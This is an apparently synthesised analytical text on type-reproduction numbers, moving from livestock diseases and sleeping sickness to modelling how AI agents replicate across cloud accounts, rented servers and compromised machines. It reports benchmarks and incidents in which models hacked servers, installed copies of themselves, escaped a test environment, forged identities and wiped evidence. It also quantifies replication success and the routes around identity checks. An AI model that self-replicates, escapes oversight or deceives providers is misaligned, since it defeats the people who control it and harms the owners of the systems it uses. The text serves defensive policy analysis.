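| 1 | undefined | no reduction is enough | undefined | no reduction is enough |

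For the farm animals, the multiplier is 7.5 at $k_{22}=0.8$, 30 at 0.9 and 120 at 0.95. If we know only that $k_{22}$ is within 0.02 of 0.95, $T$ could be anything from 5.1 to 10.8.

The effort varies less than $T$. Over that same range it goes only from 80% to 91%, because $1-1/T$ flattens out as $T$ becomes large. So an estimate of $T$ can be huge and uncertain and still be useful. In the farm example, it means that the programme has to protect nearly every animal, and the exact value of $T$ hardly matters.

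British cattle are a harder case because cattle and badgers so rarely infect each other. Badgers add almost nothing to $T$ until the chains of infection among them become very long, and then their contribution rises sharply. As $k_{22}$ goes from 0.99 to 1, the reduction needed among cattle jumps from 48% to more than any programme can deliver. No field study is likely to measure $k_{22}$ to within 0.01, so estimating the probability that it is 1 or more would be more useful than publishing a value of $T$ with an error bar. This problem does not arise in Tanzania, because the upper limits for wildlife there are 0.67 and 0.35.

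Mistakes in the entries can also lead to choosing the wrong control measure. Van den Driessche describes an anthrax model in which animals catch the disease from infected carcasses or from spores in the environment. With parameter values from the literature, one infected animal causes 1.137 new infections through carcasses and 0.114 through spores. Removing carcasses as soon as animals die prevents both kinds of infection, so $T$ is the sum, 1.25, and removing about 20% of carcasses is enough. Keeping live animals away from carcasses would require a 22% reduction in contact. Cleaning up spores cannot stop the disease alone, because infections through carcasses are enough to sustain it.

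The earlier paper behind these values swapped the two numbers. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that cleaning up spores could work and that keeping animals away from carcasses could not. The mistake would not have changed the 20% for carcass removal, which depends only on the sum of the two numbers.

### Sleeping sickness as a test

If treating one host type eliminates an infection, the other types were not a reservoir, unless something else changed at the same time. Epidemiologists have had several chances to test this with gambiense sleeping sickness, the West African form of the disease. Tsetse flies carry the parasite between people, and it also infects pigs and other animals. *Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface* reports that treating people was apparently enough to eliminate the infection on the island of Bioko in Equatorial Guinea. *Tsetse Flies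 (Glossina) as Vectors of Human African Trypanosomiasis* also reports that treating people eliminated it locally, with no measures aimed at animals.

In the terms used for host types, this is I-control of people, and its success suggests that $T$ for people was finite in those places. But livestock and wild animals sustain the East African form, rhodesiense, and people catch it from them, so treating every patient would not end it.

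The method that worked on Bioko may not work elsewhere. *Prevalence of blood and skin trypanosomes in domestic and wild fauna* found the gambiense parasite in 7.6% of animals at Campo and Bipindi in Cameroon, where doctors were diagnosing few human cases. In an earlier survey at Campo, only two of 85 blood meals identified in tsetse flies came from people. A fly has to bite people twice to carry the parasite from one person to another, so this route of transmission is proportional to the square of the human share of bites. If that share is really about 2%, people may contribute very little to transmission there, and the method could fail.

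The evidence that animals help sustain transmission is also uncertain. The test used in Cameroon may mistake other parasites for gambiense. Infected animals also tend to carry very few parasites, as *Do Cryptic Reservoirs Threaten Gambiense-Sleeping Sickness Elimination?* notes, and an animal that tests positive does not necessarily infect any flies. The same work suggests that the importance of animals may depend on the local ecosystem. If so, $T$ for people differs between areas and needs to be estimated separately in each.

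### Ages instead of groups

Real hosts do not always fit into fixed types. *Rabies Vaccination Targets for Stray Dog Populations*, which uses $T$ to set targets for vaccinating strays, has to assume that dogs never move between stray and confined. Age is even harder to treat as a fixed type, because everyone's age changes and any boundary between age groups is arbitrary.

Mathematicians therefore also treat age at infection as a continuous type. The table $K$ becomes a function $k(a,b)$, the density of new cases at age $a$ that one person infected at age $b$ causes. If $\phi(b)$ describes the ages of one generation of cases, the ages of the next are

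$$(K\phi)(a)=\int k(a,b)\,\phi(b)\,db,$$

with an integral in place of the sum along a row. Inaba and Nishiura (2008), in *The Basic Reproduction Number of an Infectious Disease in a Stable Population*, construct $K$ in this way for populations that are growing or shrinking. They find that, for the same $R_0$, a growing population needs higher vaccination coverage than a shrinking one.

The definition of $T$ hardly changes. For a programme that vaccinates children under 15, $C$ now contains all infections of children under 15, and $B$ contains all other infections. $T$ is again the spectral radius of $C(I-B)^{-1}$, provided $\rho(B)$ is below 1.

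In one case the answer is simple. Suppose that new infections are spread over the ages in the same proportions whoever causes them. $R_0$ is then the sum of a part $R_t$ from the targeted ages and a part $R_r$ from the rest, and

$$T=\frac{R_t}{1-R_r},\qquad 1-\frac1T=\frac{R_0-1}{R_t}.$$

If $R_0$ is 2 and children account for 1.2 of it, $T$ is $1.2/(1-0.8)=6$, and the programme has to protect 83% of children.

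Real contacts are less even, since children mix mostly with children, and there is usually no formula for $T$. *Approximating reproduction numbers* gives a numerical method for such models. It replaces each function of age with a polynomial, which is fixed by its values at a limited set of ages. This turns the model into two ordinary matrices, one for the targeted infections and one for everything else that happens to infected people, including ageing, recovery and untargeted infections. Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives a matrix whose spectral radius approximates $T$. Moving the untargeted infections into the first matrix gives $R_0$ instead, so the same program can calculate both. If rates of infection and recovery vary smoothly with age, the approximation should improve very quickly as more ages are used.

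### Networks

The simple formula for ages also applies to some networks, with the number of a person's connections in place of age. Morita (2020), in *Type reproduction number for epidemic models on heterogeneous networks*, uses it to work out what happens when a programme immunizes only the best-connected people. A person with $d$ connections is $d$ times as likely to catch the infection as someone with one connection, and infects $d$ times as many others. If people connect without regard to how many connections the others have, everyone with $d$ connections together contributes $\lambda d^2P(d)/\langle d\rangle$ to $R_0$. Here $P(d)$ is their share of the population, $\langle d\rangle$ the average number of connections and $\lambda$ the infection rate. For a programme aimed at people with at least $m$ connections,

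$$T=\frac{\dfrac{\lambda}{\langle d\rangle}\displaystyle\sum_{d\ge m}d^2P(d)}{1-\dfrac{\lambda}{\langle d\rangle}\displaystyle\sum_{d<m}d^2P(d)}.$$

In Morita's example, $P(d)$ is proportional to $1/d^3$ for $d$ from 2 to 10,000, and $\lambda$ is about 0.22, which makes $R_0$ equal to 3. Most people have two or three connections and a few have thousands. The formula gives these values:

| Smallest number of connections targeted | Share of population targeted | $T$ | Share of target to immunize | Share of population to immunize |
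|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (everyone) | 100% | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 12% | 4.2 | 76% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 6.3 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.65% | 16 | 94% | 0.61% |
| 29 | 0.30% | about 2,900 | 99.97% | 0.30% |
| 30 | 0.28% | undefined | no share is enough | – |

Immunizing 0.3% of the population can thus have the same effect as immunizing 67% at random. Morita proves that the total amount of vaccine always falls as the cut-off rises, whatever the distribution of connections, so the programme that uses the least vaccine is the one with the narrowest target that can still succeed. But narrow targets require near-perfect coverage. If vaccinators can reach only 80% of the people they target, the cut-off must be 7 or lower, and the programme must immunize at least 4.6% of the population.

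The savings also depend on how people are connected. Researchers still dispute whether real networks, such as those of sexual contacts, have such extreme distributions of connections. If well-connected people tend to know each other, the formula no longer holds, and $T$ has to be calculated numerically from the full matrices. Targeted control also requires finding the people with 29 or more connections, which is rarely easy.

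Even with a perfect map of the network, a cut-off of 29 would be reckless. The residual growth factor there is 0.9993, so close to 1 that rounding $\lambda$ from 0.2201 to 0.22 cuts $T$ from about 2,900 to 1,500. That change is harmless because the share to immunize barely moves. But if the true infection rate is just 0.1% higher than the estimate, people with fewer than 29 connections can sustain the infection, and the programme fails however well it is carried out. A cut-off of 20 can still succeed if the rate is almost 15% higher than the estimate, but it requires immunizing 0.6% of the population instead of 0.3%, or somewhat more if the rate is higher.

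## Where AI agents have been able to copy themselves, 2025 and 2026

Fitzpatrick and colleagues could estimate every entry of $K$ for rabies because field teams had traced hundreds of cases. Nobody has comparable data for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks on a computer. An agent reproduces when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Since 2025, researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly in laboratories, and their results are relevant to only some entries of $K$.

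The three host types here are classes of machine that differ in how a copy gets onto them. *Cloud accounts* (type 1) are accounts that an agent opens with a large provider, which may check who the customer is. *Rented servers* (type 2) come from smaller sellers, some of which take bitcoin and ask few questions. *Compromised machines* (type 3) are machines belonging to someone else that the agent breaks into, including any in a cloud provider's data centre. As before, $k_{ij}$ is the number of copies on type $i$ that one copy on type $j$ sets up in its lifetime.

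### Opening cloud accounts

The evidence on cloud accounts begins in April 2025 with *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights of the agent's model (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

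The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them scores about 50%. Models could start servers with cloud providers but had trouble setting up copies that would keep running.

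They also failed the simulated identity check completely, according to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement. An agent that cannot pass the check cannot open an account with a provider that requires one, so for those providers the first row of $K$ was probably close to zero in 2025, unless a person helped. The tests can support a low estimate but not a high one. As the institute points out, a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes each task separately might still fail to complete them all in sequence.

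These results are out of date. The institute expected better image generation to help models with the identity check. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, from August 2026, lists fake identities among the things AI models had recently created without permission. A fake identity that fools someone online would not necessarily satisfy a cloud provider, but it would be unwise to keep assuming that the identity check stops every agent.

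### Copying onto compromised servers

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole replication process in a single run. The researchers put an agent on a server with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and told it to break into a second server and install a copy there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

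| Model running the agent | Hardware the copy needs | Rental price per hour | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100 GPUs | $5–8 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100 GPU | $1–2 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 GPU | $1–2 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 GPU | $1–2 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | two H100 GPUs | $5–8 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | two H100 GPUs | $5–8 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

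The four Qwen models installed copies of themselves. They are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their weights. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 run only on servers that their developers control, so they could not copy their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 can start a Qwen agent in 81% of attempts, but that agent then succeeds only 19% of the time, and it cannot start another Claude. If the types distinguished between models, the matrix would be reducible and the 81% would contribute nothing to $R_0$. Air and colleagues use the 81% as a guide to what open-weight models may soon achieve, which seems reasonable given the pace of improvement. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded only 6% of the time on the same test. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

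Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. The 7% rate applies to an unmodified model given these particular instructions, while the 19% rate applies to an agent that is willing to go ahead.

The researchers also tested whether the copies could make copies. The success rate was 19% at the first step. When agents started from machines that earlier agents had set up, it was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. If every copy had one attempt, only about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps. The targets had a different weakness at each step, so the falling rates do not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and made three copies in succession on servers in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes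 without any human help. It shows that a chain can continue, but one successful chain is little evidence of how often that would happen.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, fairly easy flaw, no defences, and the GPUs and disk space that a copy needs. The agents also knew where to find them. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such servers on the internet, which they think is probably the main bottleneck. Their first step helps estimate the entry from rented servers to compromised machines, $k_{32}$, and the later steps help estimate the entry from one compromised machine to another, $k_{33}$. In both cases they measured only the chance of success once the agent has a suitable target.

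### A worm on 33 machines

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses an AI model to choose how to break into each machine. The researchers tested it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. They ran the test 15 times, each time starting with one copy and letting it spread for seven days. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was about five generations on average, and seven at most.

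This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring $k_{33}$, because the copies found their own targets and went on spreading. But it is hard to get a reproduction number from the results. In any outbreak that starts with one case, every later case has exactly one parent, so the average number of offspring to date is always below 1, even when the outbreak is growing fast. Here, dividing the 20.4 new copies by the 21.4 total copies, including the first, gives 0.95 per copy, which is not evidence that the worm was dying out.

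A slightly better estimate is the growth factor that would produce 20.4 new copies in five generations, which is about 1.5. This is still not an entry of $K$, which assumes that nearly every host is still susceptible. Here the worm was using up the machines in a small network. Guan and colleagues found that the number of copies at first rose roughly in a straight line, then slowed as the difficult machines remained, so there was no early exponential growth from which to estimate a factor. The experiment also ended after a week, when surviving copies could still have made more.

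The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one flaw and could be reached from every other, and no security software or staff opposed the spread. But the worm relied on a fairly small open-weight model from 2025, and the researchers left out features that would have made it harder to detect.

Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. A copy on any other machine cannot run the AI model and has to send its queries to a machine that can. In the main experiment, a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network processed these queries for all 15 runs, so the worm never had to supply its own computing power.

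The researchers tested the ability to install a copy separately. They gave the agent access to the five GPU machines in advance and had it try 32 times. It made a full copy, with its own working AI model, in 68.8% of attempts, and an ordinary copy, which depends on a model elsewhere, in 93.8%. Air and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result from Pan and colleagues, who measured 70% for full copies by another open-weight model that also had access from the start. In the main experiment, 44% of break-in attempts succeeded. Multiplying this by 68.8% gives about 30% for breaking in and then making a full copy. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different sets of machines, but it is similar to the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B.

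Because full and ordinary copies differ, compromised machines should be split into two host types, those with GPUs and those without. Even then, the next-generation matrix $K$ would not fully describe the worm's spread, because it assumes that each case causes new cases independently of the others. An infected dog can bite other dogs whether or not any other infected animal is still alive, but an ordinary copy of this worm stops working if no GPU machine is left to answer its requests.

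### Software that rents its own servers

Software can also rent servers instead of breaking into them. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote a program that shares freely licensed videos and pays for its servers from its own bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it decides whether to extend its lease or to rent another server and install a copy there, using fixed rules and no AI model. They tested it in a September 2026 simulation, running the real program in accelerated time with imitations of the bitcoin network and a server rental company.

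The simulation is the only study here that followed copies from creation to expiry. It bears on $k_{22}$, the entry for copying from one rented server to another. In the first run, the original server received €10,000, with no further income. The population grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. At a rent of €3.27 a day, the money could pay for about 3,060 server-days, however many servers shared it. Early servers could afford several copies and late ones none, so $k_{22}$ fell as the money ran out.

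In the second run, the servers received an income, and the population lasted all 510 days of the simulation, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Each server inherited a level of caution, which set how much money it had to keep in reserve when it paid for a copy. While income was flowing, servers in the less cautious half each made 0.0294 copies per day, and those in the more cautious half made 0.0198. At these rates, a server that lived 60 days, the median lifespan in this run, would make 1.8 copies if it was in the less cautious half and 1.2 if it was in the more cautious half. A server that lived 30 days would make only 0.9 or 0.6. The population can therefore grow or shrink at the same birth rate, depending on how long servers can pay their rent.

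The researchers' computer could not simulate many more than 60 servers, so they cut off all income when the number reached 60 and restored it when the number fell to 40. The actual population therefore neither grew nor declined for long. After the first 60 days, births exceeded deaths by only about ten. Under such a cap, each server has about one successor on average, so the long-run totals are little help in estimating how fast the population could have grown.

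Dogariu and Pouwelse also assumed a generous income of ten times the rent, partly because their simulated network lost about half of the payments. Real customers would have to pay about €241 a month to store a terabyte, compared with €20 to €25 for ordinary commercial storage. An AI agent would cost even more to run. Their program needs a server that costs €98 a month, while an A100 GPU costs $720 to $1,440 a month at the prices that Air and colleagues give. The simulation shows that software can handle the renting and paying by itself, at least with one seller that never refuses to sell, but whether an AI agent could earn enough to do the same is an open question.

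### Break-ins that produce no copies

In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see it as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

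It was not a case of replication, however, and OpenAI's (2026) account does not mention any model copying itself to another machine. According to OpenAI, it was testing the models' hacking abilities, and they got out of the test environment to look for the solutions. They found some in Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

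*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents in separate test environments over seven days. That count does not measure reproduction. If a company starts 1,200 agents and none of them sets up another, the reproduction number is zero. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part, but that would not have stopped any copies already running on other people's machines.

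To replicate, an agent must break into a machine and then produce a working copy of itself there, and the second step can be much harder. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control in 64% of the runs where it did not refuse and produced a copy in 19%. Using the break-in rate as an entry of $K$ would overstate replication by a factor of 18 for Claude Opus 4 and more than 3 for the Qwen model.

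In August, Transformer reported that models under test had tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, and that OpenAI had found another case of its models hacking companies. These reports describe unauthorised activity, but not a population of agents that maintains itself by copying. In its 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute said it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. None of this rules out a small population that nobody has noticed, or one that somebody has released on purpose.

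### Why a success rate is not an entry of K

An agent that succeeds in 81% of its attempts may still leave fewer than one copy, and one that succeeds in 6% may leave many. It depends on how often each copy tries and how long it lasts. Suppose that a copy on a machine of type $j$ makes $a_{ij}$ attempts per day on machines of type $i$, that each attempt succeeds with probability $s_{ij}$, and that the copy runs for $L_j$ days on average. If the rates stay constant during its life,

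$$k_{ij}=a_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,L_j.$$

The formula for an infection passed between men and women had the same form. The experiments mostly measure $s_{ij}$, the success rate per attempt. An agent that makes one attempt in its lifetime with an 81% success rate produces 0.81 copies on average, so the population shrinks, while an agent that makes 20 attempts with a 6% success rate produces 1.2, so the population grows.

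The missing quantities can determine whether the population grows or dies out. Air and colleagues cite 10 days as the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. If a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B lasts that long, makes one attempt per hour and succeeds in 19% of them, it makes 240 attempts and leaves about 46 new copies, so the population would grow explosively. But the 19% applies to a GPU server with an easy flaw and no defences. If only one server in 100 is like that and attempts on all the others fail, the copy leaves 0.46 new copies on average and the population dies out.

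In this example, the population grows if more than one server in 46 is suitable. If defenders remove each copy after 2 days instead of 10, that threshold rises to one in 9. Nobody knows the real share of suitable servers, and it affects $k_{33}$ at least as much as any of the success rates that researchers have measured.

The number of attempts also depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that never tries to copy itself has $a_{ij}=0$, however capable it is. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when their work put them under pressure and they had access to a cluster of machines. An agent whose operator tells it to spread would presumably try much more often. Agents under pressure and agents told to spread therefore need different matrices, even if they run the same AI model.

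More attempts also do not always produce proportionally more copies. In the worm experiment, 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but the worm gained control of 70% of the machines because its copies kept trying. Repeated attempts helped where the first had failed by chance, but the worm never gained control of some machines during the week. Copies can also compete for the same targets. The simple product works best early on, when there are few copies and plenty of suitable machines, which is also when $K$ applies.

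| From | To | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class | Cloud accounts | Black and colleagues: separate steps on simulated services | Success of the whole sequence, attempts, lifetime |
| Rented servers | Rented servers | Dogariu and Pouwelse: births, deaths and lifespans in a simulation | An AI model, realistic income |
| Rented servers | Compromised machines | Air and colleagues: success on weak targets | Share of suitable targets, attempts, lifetime |
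| Compromised machines | Compromised machines | Air and colleagues: later steps of a chain; Guan and colleagues: spread in one week | Share of suitable targets, lifetime when defenders respond |
| Compromised machines | Rented servers | None of these studies | Everything |

The last row is a serious gap. An agent on a compromised machine may or may not use it to earn or steal money and then rent servers. If it does, a programme that acts only on rented servers also has to deal with copies that return through compromised machines. Measuring success within one class more precisely would not show how often that happens.

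## Could hardening only cloud providers or only GPU rental markets stop AI agents?

Nobody has measured a complete next-generation matrix for AI agents, so nobody can say what share of copying attempts cloud providers would have to stop. *Hardening* a class of machines means making it harder for an agent to set up a working copy there or keep one running. In theory, hardening a single class can stop the spread only if copies on the other classes cannot sustain themselves. It also takes more effort if agents that are refused on one class try another instead (*displacement*).

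The three classes are again cloud accounts (type 1), servers from GPU rental markets (type 2) and compromised machines (type 3). Type 3 machines are called private machines here because their owners still hope to keep the agent out.

### What hardening does to the matrix

An identity check works like a vaccine and reduces a row of $K$. Closing an account works like treating a patient and reduces a column, because it ends a running copy early.

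| Class | Measures that reduce the row | Measures that reduce the column |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Identity and payment checks at sign-up | Abuse detection, account closure |
| Rented servers | The same checks, by smaller sellers | Ending a lease, refusing to renew it |
| Private machines | Fixing security flaws, stronger passwords | Finding and removing intruders |

Some measures can reduce either the row or the column, depending on when they act. A payment check at sign-up reduces the row, but the same check at every renewal reduces the column, because it shortens the time that copies already admitted can run. Abuse detection that takes days also reduces the column. If it catches a copy within minutes, before the copy can do anything, it has much the same effect as refusing the account.

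*Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are, as banks do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a version for customers that are AI agents, called Know Your Agent. A firm would establish which legal person stands behind the agent, what the agent can do, which accounts and spending limits it has, and what evidence links its actions to somebody's instructions. The firm would mostly use these checks to decide whether to let the agent in. It would also have to know who can pause the agent or revoke its access, which makes it possible to shorten a copy's life.

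Agents may be able to get around several of these measures. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Wiping the evidence is arguably worse than creating fake profiles, because a provider can close an account for abuse only if it notices the abuse. Payment checks are also weaker when a seller accepts bitcoin, because the payment reveals little about who is paying. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an agent able to get it can get almost any resource, including computing power.

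An agent can also get into the cloud without opening an account. *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the agent behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face used the cloud company Modal as a launchpad. One of Modal's customers had put an application on the open internet that ran any visitor's code without a login, and the agent used it to run its own. Modal stresses that nobody broke into its own platform. Checks on account holders would not have stopped this, because the agent could have got in even if the customer had passed the strictest identity check. In the matrix, this case belongs under private machines, even though the hardware was in the cloud.

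### Which rules are in force in late 2026

American rules matter most here because the United States supplies the most computing power for AI. It has no general rule requiring providers to verify everyone who rents a GPU.

It came closest in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The document proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, providers and their foreign resellers would run a written customer identification programme, the department could restrict access for certain foreign persons or countries, and providers would report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

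A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. The rule was aimed at foreign customers, so even if it had taken effect, an agent with a convincing American identity might have avoided the full check.

The industry objected in i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), which asked that providers be able to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train, and favoured programmes that deter abuse over compulsory identity checks. This approach is less intrusive for ordinary customers. Against replicating agents, it means reducing spread from cloud hosts (the column) instead of spread to them (the row), which works just as well if providers find the abuse quickly.

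The rules that did take effect have a different purpose, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives as preventing companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using the chips remotely. On 19 November 2026 the bureau began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. An H100 GPU has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The copies that Air and colleagues studied needed only one or two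 GPUs each.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on some model weights. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, found that the administration had been imposing many of the Diffusion Rule's KYC requirements country by country or case by case. For example, under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), to qualify for certain chip exports to China, the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

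A bill in Congress would go a little further. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. The act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but would not require them to.

For an agent that wants one GPU, then, the first and second rows of $K$ depend mainly on what each provider chooses to check.

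### An invented example with three classes

The following matrix is invented, with the classes in the order cloud, rental, private:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.5&0.3\\0.4&0.3&0.2\\0.3&0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

A copy in a cloud account makes 1.3 new copies on average, of which 0.6 are in other cloud accounts. A copy on a rented server makes 1.0, and a copy on a private machine makes 0.9. $R_0$ is 1.106, so the population grows by about 11% per generation, and reducing every entry by 9.6% would stop the growth.

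The type-reproduction number $T$ for the cloud is about 1.22, because one cloud copy leads to 0.6 more cloud copies directly and 0.62 through the other two classes.

| Class hardened | Growth factor with that class closed completely | $T$ | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.56 | 1.224 | more than 18.3% |
| Rental | 0.82 | 1.567 | more than 36.2% |
| Private | 0.92 | 2.063 | more than 51.5% |

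Controlling any one class is enough here because the other two cannot sustain the population without it. The required reductions are modest, partly because $R_0$ is close to 1. Each can be smaller still if row and column measures are combined. If identity checks stop 10% of the copies that would have reached the cloud, and account closures reduce the number of new copies set up by the remaining cloud copies by 10%, $T$ falls to $0.9\times0.9\times1.224=0.99$.

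The cloud is the best target here only because the invented numbers make it the busiest class. If identity checks already keep nearly every agent out of the large providers, the first row is close to zero and hardening them further would achieve little.

The last entry, $k_{33}$, for spread from one private machine to another, matters most to whether hardening providers can work at all. In the next table, $k_{33}$ increases while the other eight entries stay fixed.

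| $k_{33}$ | Cloud only | Rental only | Cloud and rental | Private only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18.3% | 36.2% | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.1% | 78.4% | 26.2% | 57.7% |
| 0.9 | 80.6% | no effort is enough | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| 1.1 | no effort is enough | no effort is enough | no effort is enough | 63.8% |

Private machines are a reservoir because the agents' reproduction number there is 1.1, which is above 1. Even if every cloud provider and rental market shut agents out completely, the population would still grow by 10% per generation on private machines. Hardening private machines could still work, but they have millions of owners, and no regulator can instruct all of them.

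Hardening only rental markets fails once $k_{33}$ reaches 0.775. This limit is well below 1 because copies on private machines can also spread through the cloud, which a rental programme leaves open. Hardening only cloud providers fails once $k_{33}$ reaches 0.943.

Hardening that cannot stop the spread may still be worthwhile, because slower growth gives defenders more time to find and remove copies. With $k_{33}=1.1$ and nothing hardened, the growth factor is 1.38 and the number of copies doubles in 2.1 generations. Closing the cloud raises the doubling time to about 5 generations, and closing both cloud and rental raises it to 7.3.

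### When blocked agents go elsewhere

The rule $1-1/T$ assumes that control reduces the targeted entries and leaves the others unchanged. This is usually reasonable for vaccination, because a mosquito that bites a vaccinated person does not bite an extra bird to compensate. It may not hold for AI agents, because an agent that fails to open a cloud account can immediately look for another machine.

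Suppose that hardening blocks a fraction $v$ of the copies that would have reached the cloud, and that a share $d$ of the blocked ones end up on private machines instead. The matrix becomes

$$K'=\begin{pmatrix}0.6(1-v)&0.5(1-v)&0.3(1-v)\\0.4&0.3&0.2\\0.3+0.6dv&0.2+0.5dv&0.4+0.3dv\end{pmatrix}.$$

Growth stops when the largest eigenvalue is 1, and at that point the determinant of $I-K'$ is zero. Multiplying it out gives $-0.085+(0.465-0.31d)v=0$, so the reduction needed is

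$$v=\frac{0.085}{0.465-0.31d}.$$

Without displacement this is 18.3%, as before. It rises to 27.4% if half of the blocked copies move to private machines, and to 54.8% if all of them do.

Hardening the cloud helps even when every blocked copy reappears somewhere else, because a copy on a private machine leaves only 0.9 new copies, compared with 1.3 for one in the cloud. Displacement in the other direction makes the agents reproduce faster, as the same calculation shows for other destinations.

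| Class hardened | Where blocked copies go | None move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Private machines | 18.3% | 27.4% | 54.8% |
| Cloud | Rented servers | 18.3% | 29.8% | 81.0% |
| Rental | Private machines | 36.2% | 63.0% | no effort is enough |
| Rental | Cloud accounts | 36.2% | 100% | no effort is enough |

In the last row, where half of the blocked copies move to the cloud, closing the rental markets completely only holds the population steady. A programme that hardens only rental markets is therefore much more fragile than you would expect from the 36.2% figure.

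Displacement also makes the uncertainty about private machines worse. With $k_{33}=0.7$, the required cloud-hardening effort is 39.1% if no blocked copies move, and 87.9% if half of them move to private machines. If more than 55% move there, no amount of cloud hardening is enough. Neither displacement nor this value of $k_{33}$ would defeat the programme alone.

The share $d$ counts only copies that get going in the new class, not every attempt. If all the blocked agents turn to private machines but succeed there only a third as often as they would have in the cloud, $d$ is a third. If break-ins are easier than sign-ups, $d$ can exceed 1, and in the original example cloud hardening becomes futile once $d$ passes about 1.23.

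Closing accounts probably causes less displacement than refusing to open them. A refused agent is still running somewhere and can try again, whereas a copy whose account is closed stops running unless it anticipated the closure and moved first. This is a reason to prefer column measures, such as closing accounts, even where the formula gives the same result for both kinds.

### Why 80% of providers is not an 80% reduction

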